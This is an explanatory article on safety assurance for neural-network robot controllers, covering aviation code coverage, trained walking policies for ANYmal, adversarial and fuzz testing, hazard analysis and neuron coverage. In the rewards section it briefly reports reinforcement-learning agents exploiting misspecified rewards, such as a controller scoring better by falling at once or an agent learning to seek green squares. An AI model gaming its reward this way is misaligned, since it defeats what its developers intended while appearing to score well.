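# Assurance of learned components in robots and the missing equivalent of code coverage

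## Robot control, learning and software coverage explained

Assurance is the work of gathering evidence that a system is safe enough to use. For software in aircraft and other safety-critical machines, the form of that evidence has been settled for decades. Engineers write down what the program must do, test it against those requirements, and measure how much of the code the tests ran. This measure, called code coverage, guards against untested code that no requirement calls for.

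Robots used to fit this scheme well enough because engineers wrote their controllers as equations and turned the equations into code. Many newer robots instead run neural networks, which are large numerical functions whose behaviour comes from training. Engineers can still test a network against requirements, with some difficulty, but they have no accepted way to measure how much of the network those tests exercise.

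### Control from equations

Model-based control starts from explicit equations of the robot's motion and uses them to derive a rule for driving the motors. The usual small example is an inverted pendulum, a rod that stands upright on a cart, hinged at its base. Tedrake (2024) explains in *Underactuated Robotics* that the book starts with pendulums because most robot arms with several links move like many pendulums coupled together.

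In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Feedback Example*, Alan Oppenheim works the case through. Let θ be the rod's angle from the vertical, L its length, g the acceleration due to gravity and a the acceleration of the cart. For small angles the motion follows

L·θ″ = g·θ − a + disturbances

where θ″ is the angular acceleration. If the cart stands still, a is zero, and gravity pushes the rod further in whichever direction it already leans. The angle then grows exponentially. With a rod one metre long it doubles about every 0.22 seconds.

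To keep the rod up, a sensor measures the angle many times a second and the controller moves the cart in response. The rule that turns the measurement into a cart acceleration is the feedback law:

a = K₁·θ + K₂·θ′

Here θ′ is the speed at which the rod is tipping, and K₁ and K₂ are two numbers, the gains, which the engineer chooses. Putting this law into the equation of motion gives

L·θ″ + K₂·θ′ + (K₁ − g)·θ = disturbances

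This equation describes the closed loop, the arrangement in which a controller's actions change the world and so change its next inputs. It has the same form as the equation for a weight on a spring with friction, where the spring's stiffness is K₁ − g and the friction is K₂. Any wobble dies away if both are positive, so the rod is stable when K₁ > g and K₂ > 0. If K₂ is zero, there is no friction and the rod swings for ever. The rod still falls if K₁ is zero, though more slowly, because the "spring" then pushes the rod away from upright.

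The result holds for every starting angle and speed within the small-angle approximation, whereas tests could only sample them. The rod's length does not appear in either condition, so the same gains also balance a longer rod.

Real hardware never matches its equations exactly, so control engineers use two standard numbers to measure how much mismatch a loop can tolerate. Lecturers at the University of Illinois teach them as measures of "distance to instability". The gain margin is the factor by which the strength of the loop can change before the loop becomes unstable. The phase margin is an angle that engineers can convert into the time delay the loop can tolerate.

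Suppose the rod is one metre long, K₁ is 25 and K₂ is 8. If a weak motor delivers only a fraction of the commanded acceleration, the rod stays up as long as that fraction of 25 exceeds 9.8. The motor can therefore lose about 60% of its strength, which is a gain margin of 2.55. The phase margin is 67°, or 1.17 radians, at a frequency of 7.4 radians per second. Dividing 1.17 by 7.4 gives 0.16 seconds, the longest delay between measuring and acting that the loop can tolerate.

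Engineers have to judge how much margin is enough. O'Reilly's textbook *Process Control* recommends a gain margin of at least 2.5 and a phase margin of at least 60°, while Helmersson (2017), in an exercise on a similar pendulum, treats a gain margin of 2 and a phase margin of 35° as reasonable. The margins themselves are calculated from the equations, and they measure how wrong the equations can be before the proof stops applying.

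The proof does not account for the physical limits of the hardware, because the simple equations leave them out. A motor has a top speed, and a throttle can open only so far. A control textbook that MIT hosts gives the example of a car on cruise control that meets a 6° hill. Once the throttle is fully open, the car's speed no longer affects it, so the feedback loop is broken. The controller in this case also adds up past errors, and it continues to do so while the loop is broken, which makes the car later overshoot its set speed. Engineers know this failure well, and the standard fix is an extra feedback path that stops the accumulation.

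The same textbook gives pseudocode for a complete industrial controller, with a main loop of ten lines. An engineer can identify which term of the equation each line computes.

### Networks and training

A neural network puts a much larger formula in the place of the feedback law. Its building block is a unit, which takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. The most common such function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and bias b, the output is

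h = max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. *AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020) is a report from an aerospace project whose members included Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration. It includes a diagram of a small network with three inputs, three hidden layers of six units each, and two outputs. That network has 102 weights and 20 biases, one for each unit. Networks in robots have anywhere from thousands to billions of weights and biases.

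The pendulum's feedback law is itself a weighted sum of two inputs, so a single unit without the ReLU could compute it. But K₁ is 25 because it has to exceed g by a comfortable margin, and there is no such reason for the value of a weight in the middle of a trained network. Training produced that value because, together with all the other weights, it happened to give a good score.

Supervised learning gets that score from examples with known answers. The developers collect inputs, such as camera images, and label each with the output they want. A loss function measures how far the network's answers are from the labels. The training program then calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce the loss, and moves the weight a small step that way. It repeats this over the whole collection many times.

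Reinforcement learning trains a network with rewards instead of labelled answers. At each step the network receives the state, which is a description of the robot and its surroundings, and outputs an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that rates the result. The function from state to action is called the policy, and training adjusts the network's weights to increase the reward collected over time. Redman and colleagues give the example of an autopilot that receives positive reward for steady, level flight at cruise altitude and negative reward for straying from it. Developers commonly start training in a simulator, where crashes do no physical damage.

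In *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues describe an emergency braking system that uses both supervised and reinforcement learning. They built it in CARLA, a driving simulator. One network estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead from the car's camera images. The team trained it by supervised learning on 8,160 images. A second network, trained by reinforcement learning, uses that distance and the car's speed to set the brake force. The car starts at 90 to 100 km/h, about 100 metres from a stopped vehicle, and must stop between one and three metres short of it.

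The loop runs twenty times a second, so at full speed the car travels 1.4 metres between decisions. An error in the distance estimate changes the braking, which changes the car's position and therefore the next image. A high score on a fixed set of photographs is therefore weak evidence about where the car will stop. The training images also contained only light rain, from 0 to 20 on a scale that runs to 100. Karsai and colleagues warn that predictions may have large errors when the input differs from the training data, and they changed the weather to create such a difference.

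### The learning-enabled component

Engineers call such networks learning-enabled components, or LECs. An LEC is a part of a system whose behaviour was set by training on data or experience rather than written by engineers. The term comes from Assured Autonomy, a research programme that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced in August 2017 (DARPA, 2017). The definition on DARPA's programme page, *Assured Autonomy*, is deliberately broad and includes classifiers trained on labelled data, control policies from reinforcement learning and programs that learn a machine's equations of motion.

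Robots usually use LECs for perception and control, as in the braking system. *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey* (Xiang, Musau and colleagues, 2018) uses the term in the same sense, for components whose tasks range "from classification to control".

In *Assured Autonomy*, the programme manager's briefing to prospective researchers, Neema (2017) compared two braking systems. The first was brake-by-wire operated by a driver, and the second braked autonomously using a trained perception network and a learned controller. Neema wrote that safety assurance "can be provided" for the first but "can NOT be provided" for the second. A table of targets in the same briefing listed what existing design-time methods could handle, and the entry for learning-enabled components (LECs) was "N/A".

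DARPA gave two reasons why the existing safety standards did not extend that far. The standards assumed a human in the loop, and they assumed that a system stops changing once it is in service. A developer can satisfy the second assumption by freezing the weights after training, and Redman and colleagues concluded that the first uses in commercial aviation would be limited to components that do not learn in service. But freezing the weights does not solve a harder problem. The same report explains that aviation's assurance processes need behaviour that someone has specified explicitly and can trace down to the design, and a learned network lacks this whether or not its weights are frozen.

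A robot could instead be assessed by running it long enough to count its accidents. Neema's briefing cites a RAND Corporation estimate that this would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion for self-driving cars. Simulation reduces the number of physical trials, but DARPA judged that it gave very little confidence about rare, catastrophic events. Evidence about the inside of the system would therefore be very valuable, if anyone could get it.

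### How engineers test written code

Such evidence exists for written code. The main guidance for airborne software is DO-178C, which aviation authorities accept as a way to show that software meets their rules. It grades software by design assurance level (DAL), from A, where a failure would be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Developers must produce more evidence for higher levels.

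The work begins with requirements, written so that a test can check each one. Engineers refine the high-level requirements into low-level ones and write code from those. They also keep records that link each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. This practice, called traceability, lets them find the code for any requirement and the requirement that justifies any line of code.

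Every test also needs a test oracle, a way to decide whether the result is right. In aviation, the expected result has to come from the requirement. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), written for the previous edition of the guidance, quotes the official reason. A tester who works from the code tends to take its actual output as the expected output, and then the test can hardly fail. For a network that estimates distances, a tape measure or a simulator can serve as the oracle. For a network that decides how a robot should place its feet, there may be no single right answer to compare with.

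After running the requirements-based tests, engineers measure how much of the program those tests exercised. This measure is called structural coverage, and some versions of it are stricter than others.

Statement coverage, which is required for levels A to C, requires only that every statement has run at least once. Hayhurst and colleagues show how weak this requirement is with a two-line program. The first line divides z by x if x is greater than 1 and y is 0. The second adds 1 to z if z is 2 or y is greater than 1. A single test, with x = 2, y = 0 and z = 4, runs every statement. The test would give the same result if the programmer had mistakenly typed "or" instead of "and" in the first line.

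Decision coverage, which applies to levels A and B, requires tests to make every decision in the program come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which applies only to level A, also requires tests to make each condition inside a decision both true and false, and to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself.

Take the decision (A and B) or C. To give it a meaning, suppose that a robot arm must halt if a person is in its work area (A) and the arm is moving (B), or if someone has pressed the stop button (C). Write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that 110 means a person present, the arm moving and the button not pressed. Four tests are enough:

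| Test (A, B, C) | A and B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1 | 1 (halt) |
| 010 | 0 | 0 (carry on) |
| 100 | 0 | 0 (carry on) |
| 101 | 0 | 1 (halt) |

Tests 110 and 010 differ only in A and have different outcomes, so A affects the outcome independently. Tests 110 and 100 show the same for B, and tests 100 and 101 for C. Tests 110 and 100 alone would satisfy decision coverage, since one gives true and the other false. But a program that used only B, ignoring both the person and the stop button, would also pass those two tests. It fails test 010 in the full set because it halts an arm that should keep moving.

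In general, a decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, while trying every combination needs 2ⁿ. The difference is small for three conditions, which need four tests rather than eight. Hayhurst and colleagues report a count of the logical expressions in five level A avionics units from 1995. Of roughly 20,000 expressions, four in five had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. Trying all combinations of 36 conditions at 100 tests a second would take about 22 years, while MC/DC could require as few as 37 tests.

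### What coverage is for

In the aviation guidance, coverage is a check on the tests rather than a grade for the software. If the tests exercise every requirement and some code has still not run, the software contains something the requirements do not explain.

Hayhurst and colleagues list four possible causes of unexecuted code. The tests may have gaps, or the requirements may be incomplete. The code may be dead, meaning that it can never run, or deactivated, meaning that it was deliberately included but is switched off in this version. Engineers have to find out which cause applies. They may not write a test from the unexecuted code just to raise the coverage figure, because such a test is not based on a requirement.

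The more serious concern is that software may contain functions nobody intended. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a presentation from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, quotes the guidance on this point. DO-178C calls for verification to provide "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality". Its companion volume DO-248C, which answers common questions about the guidance, lists support for that demonstration among the purposes of structural coverage analysis. Requirements-based tests cannot provide this confidence alone because they are designed to check only intended functions.

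In the tutorial's example of this check, the requirement is A and (B xor C), where "xor" means that exactly one of the two is true. The programmer mistakenly types B and (B xor C). All four accepted tests pass because the wrong formula happens to give the right answer in each. But coverage analysis shows that the tests have not fully exercised the xor in the code. The engineer discovers the mistake when going back to the requirement to write the missing test.

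Full coverage does not show that a program is correct. Suppose an output must switch on when altitude is greater than 2,500. Tests at 25 and 32,000 satisfy MC/DC, but a program that switched at 10,000 would pass both. Confirming the threshold requires tests at 2,499, 2,500 and 2,501, which are chosen from the requirement. Coverage also cannot reveal anything the programmer left out, because it measures only the code that exists. Hayhurst and colleagues write that the industry relies on coverage because nobody had found an objective test measure of software quality, and the statistical methods that work for physical devices do not carry over to software.

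All of this depends on each part of the code being there for a reason. Cofer objects to treating an LEC the same way because nothing in its source code traces back to a design intention, so structural coverage cannot show the absence of surprises. Redman and colleagues compare pruning a trained network to removing dead code. Developers often prune a network by deleting the weights and units that contribute least, sometimes more than 90% of them, with little effect on performance. The analogy is loose because no input can reach dead code, whereas a pruned weight usually did take part in the calculation and only had a small effect on the data that someone checked. Researchers have still tried to define a coverage measure for the inside of a network, while aviation bodies have been working out how a learned component could be certified without one.

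Even for written code, coverage is only one piece of evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. (Neema uses the term assurance case for a chain of reasoning from evidence to a claim.) The setting is called the operational design domain, or ODD, and it lists the conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as dry roads in daylight below a certain speed. US airworthiness rules require equipment to perform its intended function "under all foreseeable operating conditions". Redman and colleagues point out that for a learned flight control function those conditions can be infinite, and include rain, ice, dust, changing light and failing sensors. They add that a developer may have to limit the conditions before anyone can show that the function is safe.

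## Legged robots: from modelled dynamics to trained controllers

A walking robot has to balance like the rod on its cart, but on feet that keep leaving the ground. Each time a foot lands or lifts, the forces on the body change abruptly, and engineers cannot fix the timing in advance. ANYmal is a four-legged robot about the size of a dog, weighing some 32 kg, with three motors in each leg. For years its best controllers were based on explicit models of its dynamics. Then Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, trained a neural network that made the same robot walk faster and more accurately.

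### Walking from a model

The older kind of controller is a chain of modules. A state estimator combines joint angles with accelerometer and gyroscope readings to estimate the body's tilt and velocity. A footstep planner models the robot as a single mass on massless legs and calculates where the next foot should land. Another module plans the foot's path through the air, and a tracking controller drives the motors so that the foot follows it.

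Many designs also optimise the forces at the feet, using model predictive control (MPC). Many times a second, a solver looks for the foot forces that best keep the body on course over the next fraction of a second. To prevent slipping, the sideways force at a foot must not exceed μ times the vertical force, where μ is the friction coefficient. An engineer can find that inequality in the program and test it.

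The modules exchange physical quantities such as body height and foot position, so engineers can tune each one separately. But Hwangbo and colleagues describe highly trained engineers spending months on a controller for each new robot, or even each new manoeuvre. The models are also accurate only for a small range of motion, and engineers have to keep each module within it. As a result, the robot accelerates slowly and keeps its body fixed upright.

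### Training a walker

Hwangbo and colleagues began with a simulator of the robot ANYmal. The laws of mechanics describe its rigid parts well, and design drawings supplied the masses. The joints were harder to model because each contains a motor, gears, a spring and several nested control loops with delays. The team moved the real robot's legs for less than four minutes, recorded over a million samples, and trained a small network to predict a joint's torque from its recent motion. They added this actuator network to the simulator and trained the controller there, so the controller's training relied on another learned component.

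The reward had eight terms. Two measured how closely the body followed the commanded speed and turning rate. The other six penalised motor torque, fast joint movement, feet at the wrong height, slipping feet, a tilted body and abrupt changes in torque.

The team also varied the physics, a technique called domain randomisation, so that the policy could not depend on one exact robot. They trained on 30 versions of ANYmal, with masses changed by up to 15% and centres of mass shifted by up to 2 cm. They added random noise to the measured speeds to imitate imperfect sensors.

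The policy was a small network with two hidden layers, of 256 and 128 units. Its inputs were the body's tilt and speed, the joint angles, a short history of the joints' motion and the operator's command. Its output was a target angle for each of the 12 joints. A fixed rule, much like the pendulum's feedback law, turned these angles into torques. Training took four hours on a desktop computer and covered nine days of simulated walking.

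Transfer to hardware then meant copying the weights to the robot's onboard computer. In a 30-second test with random commands, one policy had an average speed error of 0.14 metres per second, compared with 0.23 for the best model-based controller, and used about 30% less torque. A second policy ran at 1.5 metres per second, above ANYmal's previous record of 1.2. A third got the robot back on its feet from all nine fallen positions tested. The policies kept working for more than three months while people added up to 2 kg of equipment to the robot and fitted a drive with a spring three times stiffer.

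Later work trained controllers faster and on rougher ground. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) simulated thousands of ANYmals at once on a single graphics processor. A robot that crossed its patch of terrain moved to a harder one, with step height increasing from 5 to 20 cm. Every ten seconds the simulator gave each robot a random push. Training took under 20 minutes, whereas a comparable earlier policy had needed 120 hours.

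By 2026, trained walking controllers had spread well beyond research quadrupeds. In the opinion piece *We know how to build smarter robots*, Kolhar (2026), a test engineer at the humanoid maker Figure AI, notes that anyone can buy a humanoid for $14,000, although there is no standard protocol for testing it. Some researchers have also replaced the physics simulator with a network that predicts the robot's next state, and trained ANYmal policies in it.

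Most of these robots still use some written control. The policies of Hwangbo and Rudin set targets for a conventional joint controller. Rudin and colleagues also cite two systems for rough terrain that combined learning with optimal control. Such hybrids help assurance only if the written layer limits what the network can do. When a network adjusts the goals of an MPC solver, the friction inequality still applies to the forces the solver plans. If a planner instead passes footholds to a network that moves the legs, engineers can check the plan but have no guarantee that the feet will follow it.

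### The gap between simulation and reality

A trained walker gets nearly all its experience in simulation, and most of its testing happens there too. The value of both depends on how closely the simulator matches the robot. Hwangbo and colleagues repeated the same training with two other motor models, one that assumed ideal motors and one that used detailed equations the team had tuned for more than a week. On the real robot, neither policy could take a single step without falling.

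The learned motor model was good enough, but it was less accurate when the trained walking policies were moving the legs. Its average error was 0.74 newton metres on data collected like its training data and 0.97 on data from those policies, which moved the joints in ways that the four minutes of recordings had not fully captured. This is the same closed-loop problem as in the braking example, but here it affects the test equipment.

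*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) provides evidence against accepting a simulator solely because it predicts the robot's motion accurately enough. Singh took a published network that simulates ANYmal D, a newer version of the robot, and briefly retrained 18 copies of it on new data. All 18 then predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced policies that failed to walk. As few as 20 retraining steps were enough to cause this. Singh tested one robot and one gait, using a hand-built physics model and no hardware, so the audit cannot show how often this happens elsewhere.

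Domain randomisation deals with the gap differently, by training the policy on a range of possible robots, and works only if the real robot lies within that range. *Towards bridging the gap* (2025), on transfer for diverse legged robots, shows that researchers were still looking for a systematic method six years after the first ANYmal results.

### Rewards and requirements

Developers can still write pass/fail requirements for a walking robot with a trained controller, such as a limit of 40 newton metres on each joint's torque or a rule that the body must never touch the ground, and test them on the finished robot. In conventional software, engineers also trace low-level requirements to the code. A trained policy has no such requirements to link "follow the commanded speed" to the 32,768 weights between its two hidden layers.

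The reward lists what the developers want, but it is not a substitute for safety requirements. It adds its terms together, so a good score on one can offset a bad score on another, which no safety engineer would allow in a requirement. Hwangbo and colleagues published their weights, so these trade-offs can be calculated. At full strength, the penalty for one foot sliding at 1 metre per second is 2 points per second. The penalty is about the same when all 12 motors produce 5.8 newton metres each, because 0.005 × 12 × 5.8² is about 2. A fall subtracts 1 point, as much as half a second of sliding, and the robot also loses whatever reward it would have received by walking on.

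Some parts of a reward exist only to make training work. If the penalties for effort are too high, the robot scores best by standing still. With a common way of scoring speed errors, an untrained controller collects such large penalties that it scores better by falling at once, which ends the episode. Hwangbo and colleagues avoided the first problem by starting most penalties at 30% of their final strength, and the second by capping the penalty for speed errors. Rudin and colleagues added a term for longer steps because the resulting gait looked better.

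Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, describe the general problem as a mismatch between the specified reward and the intended one. They add that a high score can mislead even when the reward is right. In their example, an agent seems to have learned to reach a goal square on a grid but has actually learned to go to green squares.

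Some training methods treat safety limits as constraints that the policy may break only with a bounded probability. Developers must still define those limits first. They must also test the trained policy against them, because a high reward is not evidence that the robot stayed within the limits.

### What the other checks can still inspect

A **design review** of a model-based walker covers the equations, the approximations and the range in which they hold. For a trained walker, reviewers can read the reward, the list of inputs, the network's size and the randomisation ranges. From these they can find gaps in the training conditions, but they cannot tell what the policy will do. Hwangbo and colleagues, for example, expected errors of up to about 20% in the robot's inertial properties but varied the masses by only 15%. Rudin and colleagues drew the ground's friction coefficient from 0.5 to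 1.25, and a reviewer should ask about icy floors, where it can be much lower.

**Stability analysis** carries over less well to trained policies. The pendulum's margins were calculated from a feedback law with two gains. Engineers can also calculate a margin for model-based walkers, although the proof applies only to a simplified robot. For a trained policy, they can measure a margin by increasing a disturbance until the robot falls. A calculated margin guarantees that the model stays stable up to the limit, whereas a measured margin shows only that one particular disturbance of that size made the robot fall, and a smaller, better-chosen disturbance might do the same.

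Unit tests of a footstep planner compare its output with a foothold calculated by hand, but there is no such reference answer for the joint targets from a policy network. The ordinary code around the network is still worth testing. Singh rebuilt the learned simulator, compared it bit for bit with the published version, and found that the published evaluation code supplied every joint command one step late. Another fault joined the end of one recording to the start of the next in 3.5% of the training samples.

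Structural coverage is trivial to achieve for a learned controller, because the program that runs a network multiplies and adds in the same order whatever the input, so a single test executes practically every statement. Hwangbo and colleagues point out that their walking and recovery policies share the same code and differ only in their weights. A network with random weights would get the same coverage score, even though the robot would fall over immediately.

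Engineers repeat **regression tests** after a change to check that nothing else broke. In a modular controller, a new footstep planner leaves the state estimator's code unchanged, and traceability records help engineers decide which tests to rerun. Retraining a policy can change every weight at once, so the earlier results apply to a different function and developers have no sound basis for keeping any of them. This includes the results of hardware tests, because Hwangbo and colleagues found that two policies could perform alike in simulation and very differently on the robot. When training takes 20 minutes, a team can produce new policies much faster than it can test them.

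### Searching for falls

Because there is so little to inspect inside the policy, most of the evidence has to come from trying to make the robot fall. Random pushes are a weak way to do this. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, instead trained a second network, the adversary, to make the robot fall. The adversary received the same inputs as the walking policy and was penalised for every moment the robot stayed up. The team also forced its output to change smoothly, because an unrestricted adversary flips between extremes, which real disturbances rarely do.

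The first test, in simulation, used a simple ANYmal policy that walked on flat ground, with pushes of up to 100 newtons in each direction. Four standard tests, which used constant, periodic or sudden pushes within the same limits, caused no falls in 1,000 trials. The adversary made the robot fall every time. The 1,000 trials without a fall are therefore good evidence that the policy can handle random pushes, but very little evidence that it can handle the worst ones.

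The main target was a much tougher policy that a winning team had used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robot competition held in underground environments. The adversary could change three things:

| What the adversary changed | Limit |
|---|---|
| Commanded speed and turning rate | ±0.5 m/s and ±0.5 rad/s |
| Error in the robot's estimate of its own tilt and heading | ±3° |
| Forces on the feet | ±15 newtons |

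Forces on the feet, false orientation readings and misleading commands did not make the robot fall individually, but any two together did. The policy would therefore have passed tests that varied one factor at a time. On the real robot, the team used only false orientation readings and misleading commands, since they could not apply exact forces to the feet. ANYmal lost its balance on flat ground when the orientation errors reached 3° and stayed up when they were limited to 2°, just as in simulation. Such errors are realistic, since the team measured peaks of almost 3° during ordinary walking indoors.

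They also invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to attack the simple policy with joysticks. Only three toppled the robot in the five minutes they had. The comparison favours the adversary, which had a whole training run to learn its attacks, but it suggests that informal testing by experts misses weaknesses of this kind.

Shi and colleagues then retrained the tougher policy, using the adversary's disturbances in place of the usual random ones 5% of the time. A new adversary could not make the retrained robot fall, even with orientation errors of 5°, and the robot's walking accuracy barely changed. But after the simple policy was retrained against pushes from one side, the robot using it still fell when a new adversary pushed from the other. Each adversary's training run tends to settle on one form of attack, so a failed attack does not rule out other weaknesses. The team acknowledges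 this and adds that its attacks did not alter the policy's 208 terrain measurements.

The same method also toppled a simulated robot under MPC, so these weaknesses are not unique to neural networks. Engineers can trace a fall under MPC through the planned forces to a module and correct it, whereas they usually repair a trained policy with more training and must then repeat the earlier tests. Researchers have since extended adversarial training to humanoids, for example in *Keep on Going* (2025).

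Software testers use a less demanding kind of search called fuzzing, which runs a program on many automatically altered inputs. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five fuzzing methods with plain random testing on three simulated tasks. In one task, a two-legged walker crossed rough ground, and its policy fell in 1.6% of random trials. To exclude terrain that no robot could cross, the study counted a fall only if a second, independently trained policy succeeded in the same conditions. This is a workable oracle, although it discards any weakness that both policies share.

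Each method had 12 hours. The table shows results for four of the six methods, averaged over five runs. "Kinds of fall" is the number of groups a clustering program sorted the falls into, based on the robot's motion.

| Method | Tests run | Falls found | Falls per 100 tests | Kinds of fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 444,764 | 8,026 | 1.8 | 15.8 |
| MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 11,945 | 3.3 | 13.0 |
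| QDFuzz (seeks varied failures) | 131,919 | 7,330 | 5.6 | 16.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz (seeks new state sequences) | 7,413 | 97 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

MDPFuzz found the most falls, but random testing found more kinds of falls, so the number of falls is a poor measure of how thorough a search was. Kang and colleagues also report that the methods rarely found failures from the same starting conditions. If several searches keep finding different failures, each search is still far from finding all of them.

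### Counting visited states

For written code, structural coverage helps testers decide when to stop searching. Kolhar asks developers to define adequate coverage for a trained robot before they deploy it, but does not propose a definition. Researchers have suggested several definitions, mostly based on the situations the policy has encountered.

The simplest coverage measure divides the range of every measurement into bins and calculates the share of the resulting cells that the tests have visited. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) uses 5, 10 or 100 bins for each measurement, which is manageable for a toy problem with two measurements. The state of ANYmal D in Singh's audit has 45 numbers, so five bins each would give 5⁴⁵ cells, or about 3 × 10³¹. If each of the roughly quarter of a billion steps in Hwangbo's training run had landed in a different cell,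 the run would have covered about one cell in 10²³. Most of the cells are also physically impossible, such as a body at rest with every joint at full speed in mid-air, and nobody knows how many are possible, so there is no meaningful total to count as 100% coverage.

Other proposals make the space smaller. *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) projects the states onto fewer dimensions before counting. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, lists metrics that count single measurements, pairs or larger combinations. Counting pairs is feasible, since 45 measurements form 990 pairs, and dividing each measurement into five bins gives 24,750 cells in total. But a fall can depend on a combination of tilt, speed, foot position and push, and a test suite can cover every pair without producing that combination.

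MDPFuzz in its original form scored whole trajectories, meaning the sequence of states in one test. It estimated how familiar a sequence s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on was, given the earlier tests:

d = p(s₀) × p(s₀, s₁)/p(s₀) × p(s₁, s₂)/p(s₁) × …

Here p(s₀) is the estimated density of earlier test states around s₀, and each fraction estimates how common it is for one state to follow the other. A low d means the trajectory is unfamiliar, so the program keeps that test as a starting point for new ones. The formula measures novelty, not the share of possible behaviour that has been tested, so a tester cannot use it to decide when to stop.

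State coverage also turned out to be a poor guide to failures. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2024), Mazouni, Gotlieb and two colleagues rebuilt the method after finding serious bugs in the original code. They tested it on seven tasks, and in most cases it found more faults without the coverage score. Kang and colleagues likewise attribute the success of their updated MDPFuzz mainly to speed. SeqDivFuzz, which they describe as guided by state coverage, found the fewest failures on two of their three tasks, partly because it ran so few tests. But on the walker it also found fewer falls per test than random testing did.

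Aviation uses coverage differently, to check whether the tests left anything unexplained. A measure that fails to guide a search could still be useful for that check. State coverage cannot serve this purpose either, because engineers can find out why a line of code was not executed, but an unvisited cell usually means only that robots do not move that way.

### Hazard analysis for a trained policy

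Testers can also start from the harm they want to prevent and work back to the conditions worth testing. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is an established method for this. Analysts using it treat an accident as a failure of control. For each control action, they check whether harm could result if the controller omits it, gives it in the wrong situation, gives it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long.

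The analyst needs a diagram of the controller's parts and the commands that pass between them, but an end-to-end policy has no such parts. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) divides the mission into phases instead. Its test case is a simulated delivery drone, whose phases are takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. For each phase, the analyst asks the four questions, tests the policy under a grid of disturbances such as wind, sensor noise and delay, and looks for the causes of any failures. The findings lead to limits on where the drone may fly or to changes in the reward and training.

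In the team's obstacle-avoidance tests, the drone passed a single tree in all 20 trials without wind. Its success rate fell to 95% in a wind of 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, it was 90%. The analysts found that the drone's avoiding actions were too weak with the three trees, and sometimes too weak and sometimes too strong in the wind of 9 metres per second.

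It is hard to accept their conclusion that the policy was safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with winds of up to 4.5 metres per second. Their first safety constraint required the drone to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, but the drone came closer than that even in windless trials that they counted as successes. The hazard analysis had produced the right requirement, but the success rate did not count violations of it. At the edge of the approved range, the success rate was 95%, which still means one failure in 20 trials.

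The team acknowledges two other limits. Experts must choose the phases by hand, and a grid of disturbances can miss rare combinations like the ones that toppled ANYmal. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) extends the analysis to data collection and training, where many of the faults in a learned component begin.

An earlier presentation, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025), reported that adding wind to the training raised the drone's success rate in strong wind from 55% to 95%. It gave no new figures for still air or for the three trees, although retraining had changed the policy in those conditions too.

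## Neuron coverage: code coverage copied to neural networks

A single test executes practically every statement in a walking policy's program, as it does for neural networks in general. Researchers who wanted a coverage measure for networks therefore counted something else. Most chose neurons, the units that add up weighted inputs, and measured which ones a set of tests switched on.

### One input runs all the code

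Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) demonstrated the problem in *DeepXplore* on 15 networks, three for each of five tasks: reading handwritten digits, labelling photographs, steering a car from camera images, detecting malicious PDF files, and detecting malicious Android apps. They gave each network ten randomly chosen inputs and recorded which lines of its Python code ran. Coverage was 100% for all 15, and for most a single input was enough. Yet ten frames from a car's camera are almost no evidence about how a steering network will behave at dusk or in rain.

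Pei and colleagues reasoned that a network's rules are in its neurons rather than its code. They imagined a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars, with one neuron that responds to noses and another to the colour red. A picture of a clown activates both neurons, and the network might wrongly label it a car. Random test pictures will rarely include a clown, just as random tests of a program rarely reach a branch that runs for only one input value.

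They defined neuron coverage as the share of neurons that at least one test switches on. For a set of tests T and a threshold t,

neuron coverage = (number of neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one test in T) / (number of neurons)

(The formula in the paper has "for all" tests, but the text makes clear that one is enough.) Tests can meet this definition without including the clown. An ordinary face switches on the nose neuron and a red car switches on the other, so these two pictures cover both neurons without testing the combination.

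The table compares the two kinds of coverage for the same ten inputs. Pei and colleagues rescaled outputs to between 0 and 1 where layers had different ranges, then set the threshold at 0.75.

| Task | Code coverage | Neuron coverage of the three networks |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100% | 25.7% to 33.1% |
| Photographs | 100% | 0.3% to 1.5% |
| Steering | 100% | 2.5% to 3.9% |
| PDF files | 100% | 17.3% to 19.8% |
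| Android apps | 100% | 10% to 28.6% |

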